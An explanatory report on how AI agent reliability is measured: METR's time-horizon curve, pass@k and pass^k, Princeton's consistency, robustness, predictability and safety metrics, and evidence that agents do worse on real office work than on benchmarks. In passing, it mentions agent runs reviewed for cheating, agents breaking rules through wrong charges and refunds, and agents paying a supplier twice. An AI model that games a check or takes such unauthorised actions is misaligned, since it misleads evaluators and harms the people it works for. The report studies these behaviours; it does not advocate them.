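A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed if given the same task again. That depends on how many errors the agent makes and how many of them it or its scaffold repairs. Tests of whole tasks combine these effects into one result per run. Since GPT-4, the length of software task that the best agents can complete has grown from minutes to hours, but researchers at Princeton University who ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks found that reliability had improved only slightly.

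### Timing people to measure agents

METR bases its time horizon on how long people take to complete tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

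METR then runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for cheating in any that seem suspicious. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how much its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α / β. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved 1.39 / β times. With β = 0.6, that is 2.3 halvings, or a factor of five. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours.

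The table shows how fast the 50% horizon has grown. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from several publications and METR changed its set of tasks along the way.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the agent, and that METR had often estimated how long those few took humans instead of measuring it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

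On 20 November, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

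Time horizons are easy to overinterpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. A task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because many people or agents could divide them up, so a project that runs for days is not necessarily a long task. The first stage of the Bun port, in which agents translated 1,448 files, was closer to a large collection of shorter tasks.

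METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If the scoring program rejected correct work on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates to the reliability levels that matter most for unattended work.

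### What the minutes stand for

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for agents. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct.

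Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, on all 12 of their measures. Most of that gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction provides little information about current agents.

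Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated an ability score for each model from the tasks it solved, without converting the score to minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. So METR's plot may be a good record of how agents' ability has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

The critique is stronger when applied to forecasts. METR's tasks took people up to 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate in longer ones. Human time also predicts difficulty better in some kinds of work than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the relationship is weak in video understanding, and another study that found it weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

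### Running the same task again

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might have an even chance on every two-hour task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. A user would have to treat these two agents very differently.

Researchers use two measures to tell such cases apart. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Wang and colleagues, who traced the case of the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner, give the usual way to estimate both from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded:

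pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three runs fail in only one of these choices, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%, and the agent looks nearly perfect. The same agent looks quite unreliable on pass^3, which is 35/120, or 29.2%, because all three runs succeed in only 35 of the choices.

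The relevant measure depends on the work. Pass@k is the better guide for someone searching for a proof that Lean can check, because they need only one success and can discard the failures. A shop whose agent handles refunds needs every refund to be right, so pass^k is more relevant there. A high pass@k is also little use if the user can't tell which attempt succeeded.

Both formulas assume that every attempt starts from the same state. Benchmarks ensure this by resetting the environment, but an agent that has sent emails or deleted a table has changed the starting state for its next attempt. On Recovery-Bench, models scored much lower when they took over from a failed run, though harder tasks may explain some of the drop. Pass@k can therefore overstate an agent's chance of success on tasks with lasting side effects.

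METR's data on GPT-5 fall between the two extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this pattern with an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task, assuming that GPT-5's chance on the mixed tasks was also 50%.

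| Result | One third always, one third never, one third even | Even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds | 62% | 88% |
| At least one of six runs succeeds | 66% | 98% |
| All six runs succeed | 34% | 1.6% |

With GPT-5's pattern, retrying soon stops helping much. Three attempts take the agent from 50% to about 62%, and further attempts could add at most about four more points. On the tasks it always fails, the agent needs something a retry doesn't provide, such as a missing fact, a better diagnosis or a stronger model. The pattern does help when consistency matters, because the agent would succeed six times out of six on about a third of the tasks instead of almost none.

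"Always" and "never" are approximate here, since METR normally runs each task only six times. An agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs about 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may still have had a real chance of failing some of the tasks it seemed to have mastered.

As with GPT-5, a model usually either succeeds on all its runs of a task or fails on all of them. This happened in 83% of cases across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the task's length.

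Zhao, who studied whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task, cites fits by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. This length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the agent's ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an even chance of four successes would require about an 84% chance of success per run, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. METR found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the gap at 84% would be even larger. The smaller gap in the fits suggests that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

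The agreement between runs may make an agent look more consistent than it is. Zhao points out that runs launched together can share a technical fault, or can be nearly identical because the model's output varies so little. Runs launched on different days would be a better test.

Differences between tasks also affect what an 80% horizon means. Suppose an agent has an 85% chance of success on nine in ten one-hour tasks and no chance on the tenth. Its success rate is above 80% on a typical task but averages 76.5% across all of them. Zhao cites Moss's analysis of METR's data, in which using the typical task rather than the average changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The agent is much more reliable for a user who can recognise the impossible tasks in advance.

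### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve metrics, in four groups, to measure reliability separately from average success rate. *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result. *Robustness* is whether performance holds up under faults and rewording. *Predictability* is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm it does.

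Their metric for consistent outcomes starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent completes a particular task. The task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, because its result never varies. GPT-5's pattern of thirds would score about 0.67.

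For faults, the metric is the agent's accuracy when its tools break divided by its accuracy when they work, capped at 1. The main metric for telling good work from bad, called discrimination, takes pairs of one successful and one failed run and is the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. For safety, one metric is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rules, and another weights each violation by its severity.

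Princeton also maintains a website with results for agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on GAIA's general-assistant questions and τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks. Its *Key Findings* reports that over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in the highly structured tests and barely in the open-ended ones. Every model had a substantial gap between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed).

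Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action from run to run than at performing them in the same order. Varying the order may be harmless when an agent is looking up facts, but it can change the outcome when an action is irreversible. In the shop example, comparing the dates and deleting the old table are both reasonable steps, but the order dates survive only if the agent does the comparison first.

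Agents' stated confidence also came to match their average success rate more closely, but they did not consistently get better at recognising which runs had failed, and on some benchmarks they got worse at it. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone find the 30% that failed. Recognising failures is more useful for recovery, because an agent or its scaffold has to decide which results to check again.

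Models did much better on robustness to faults, where most scored close to the maximum, and *Key Findings* concludes that agents handle genuine technical failures gracefully. ToolMaze, which planted faults in simulated tools, suggests that this depends on the kind of fault. By the same ratio, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 0.98 on ToolMaze when the fault was visible and temporary and the model had been warned, but only 0.33 when the fault was silent and permanent. A near-perfect robustness score therefore suggests that an agent can handle timeouts and error messages, but it isn't good evidence that the agent can handle believable wrong values.

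Rewording a request without changing the task affected some models far more than others. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. When the researchers removed tasks with grading errors, almost every agent scored better on safety and predictability, so some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark.

*Key Findings* also reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but the consistency formula could also explain the result. A small model that fails a hard task every time scores 1 for it, while a larger model that solves the same task half the time scores 0. Most users would prefer the larger model, so the consistency score has to be read alongside accuracy.

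Another review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), accepts the four groups but argues that systems that act on the outside world also need to be tested on whether they can recover and whether people can govern them. It also notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Neither pass^k nor the time horizon distinguishes an agent that leaves a report unfinished in one task out of twenty from one that pays a supplier twice at the same rate.

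### Longer runs and messier work

In March 2025, METR thought agents were held back more by trouble stringing actions together than by a lack of skill at single actions. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that the agents of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job.

The first results of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, illustrated this in the same year. Each decision was simple, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got caught up in an irrelevant problem, then fell into a loop from which it seldom recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Agents have become much more capable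 since then.

Agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, an agent that completes half of tasks of one length would complete about 23% of tasks four times as long. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would complete only about 6%.

An agent's reliability may depend as much on the kind of work as on its length. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

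AI companies have begun to publish similar evidence from their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A manager deciding what to delegate would need to know this difference, which an average success rate would hide.

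Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

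Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR did not measure it, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier tasks. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. These problems make the exact ratios doubtful, but they probably don't account for the whole gap. METR's description of its tasks gives reason to expect a gap, because real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that an outsider lacks.

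OpenAI's figures also suggest a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than METR found. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In METR's tests, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon. The 46% and 12-minute figures may refer to different models or months, so the comparison is rough. The wider gap would mean that agents at work fail a fair number of short tasks while completing many long ones, as one would expect if missing information caused many of the failures.

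Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the actual work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its capabilities index. This result doesn't show how far short the models fell, and an agent that can't replace an employee can still save a great deal of time. But these were among the strongest models available, so unreliability in ordinary office work isn't limited to the older agents in the academic studies.

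### How both trends can be true

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring progress in different kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve models there. The same checks help an agent recover, because a failed test or a rejected proof reveals an error that might otherwise go unnoticed. METR's original tasks provide this kind of feedback, but airline customers and research managers rarely give feedback as clear.

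The consistency metric can also stand still while an agent becomes more useful. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks it never solves | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of succeeding four times out of four (pass^4) | 42.5% | 62.5% |

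The later model is more accurate and much more likely to succeed four times in a row, but its consistency is the same because twenty tasks have moved from "never" to "sometimes" and another twenty from "sometimes" to "always". An agent that keeps extending its abilities will always have some tasks that it completes only some of the time. This can't explain all of Princeton's result, since overall reliability also includes confidence, robustness and safety. Still, an agent can become less likely to fail a particular task even if its overall reliability has barely improved.

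People also change what they ask for as agents improve. If an agent's 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to about 86% on METR's curve with β = 0.6. But a user who moves on to eight-hour tasks will still see it fail half the time, and each failure will waste more work and take longer to review.

Wang and colleagues recommend calculating the cost of each success, including failed attempts, recovery and the time people spend reviewing the work. If each run costs $10 and each review costs $40, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $100 per success, and one that succeeds 90% of the time costs about $56. *Key Findings* distinguishes agents that assist people from agents that replace them. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose user reads every change. For an agent that manages a database alone, a 90% success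 rate is unacceptable if nobody can predict which runs will fail.
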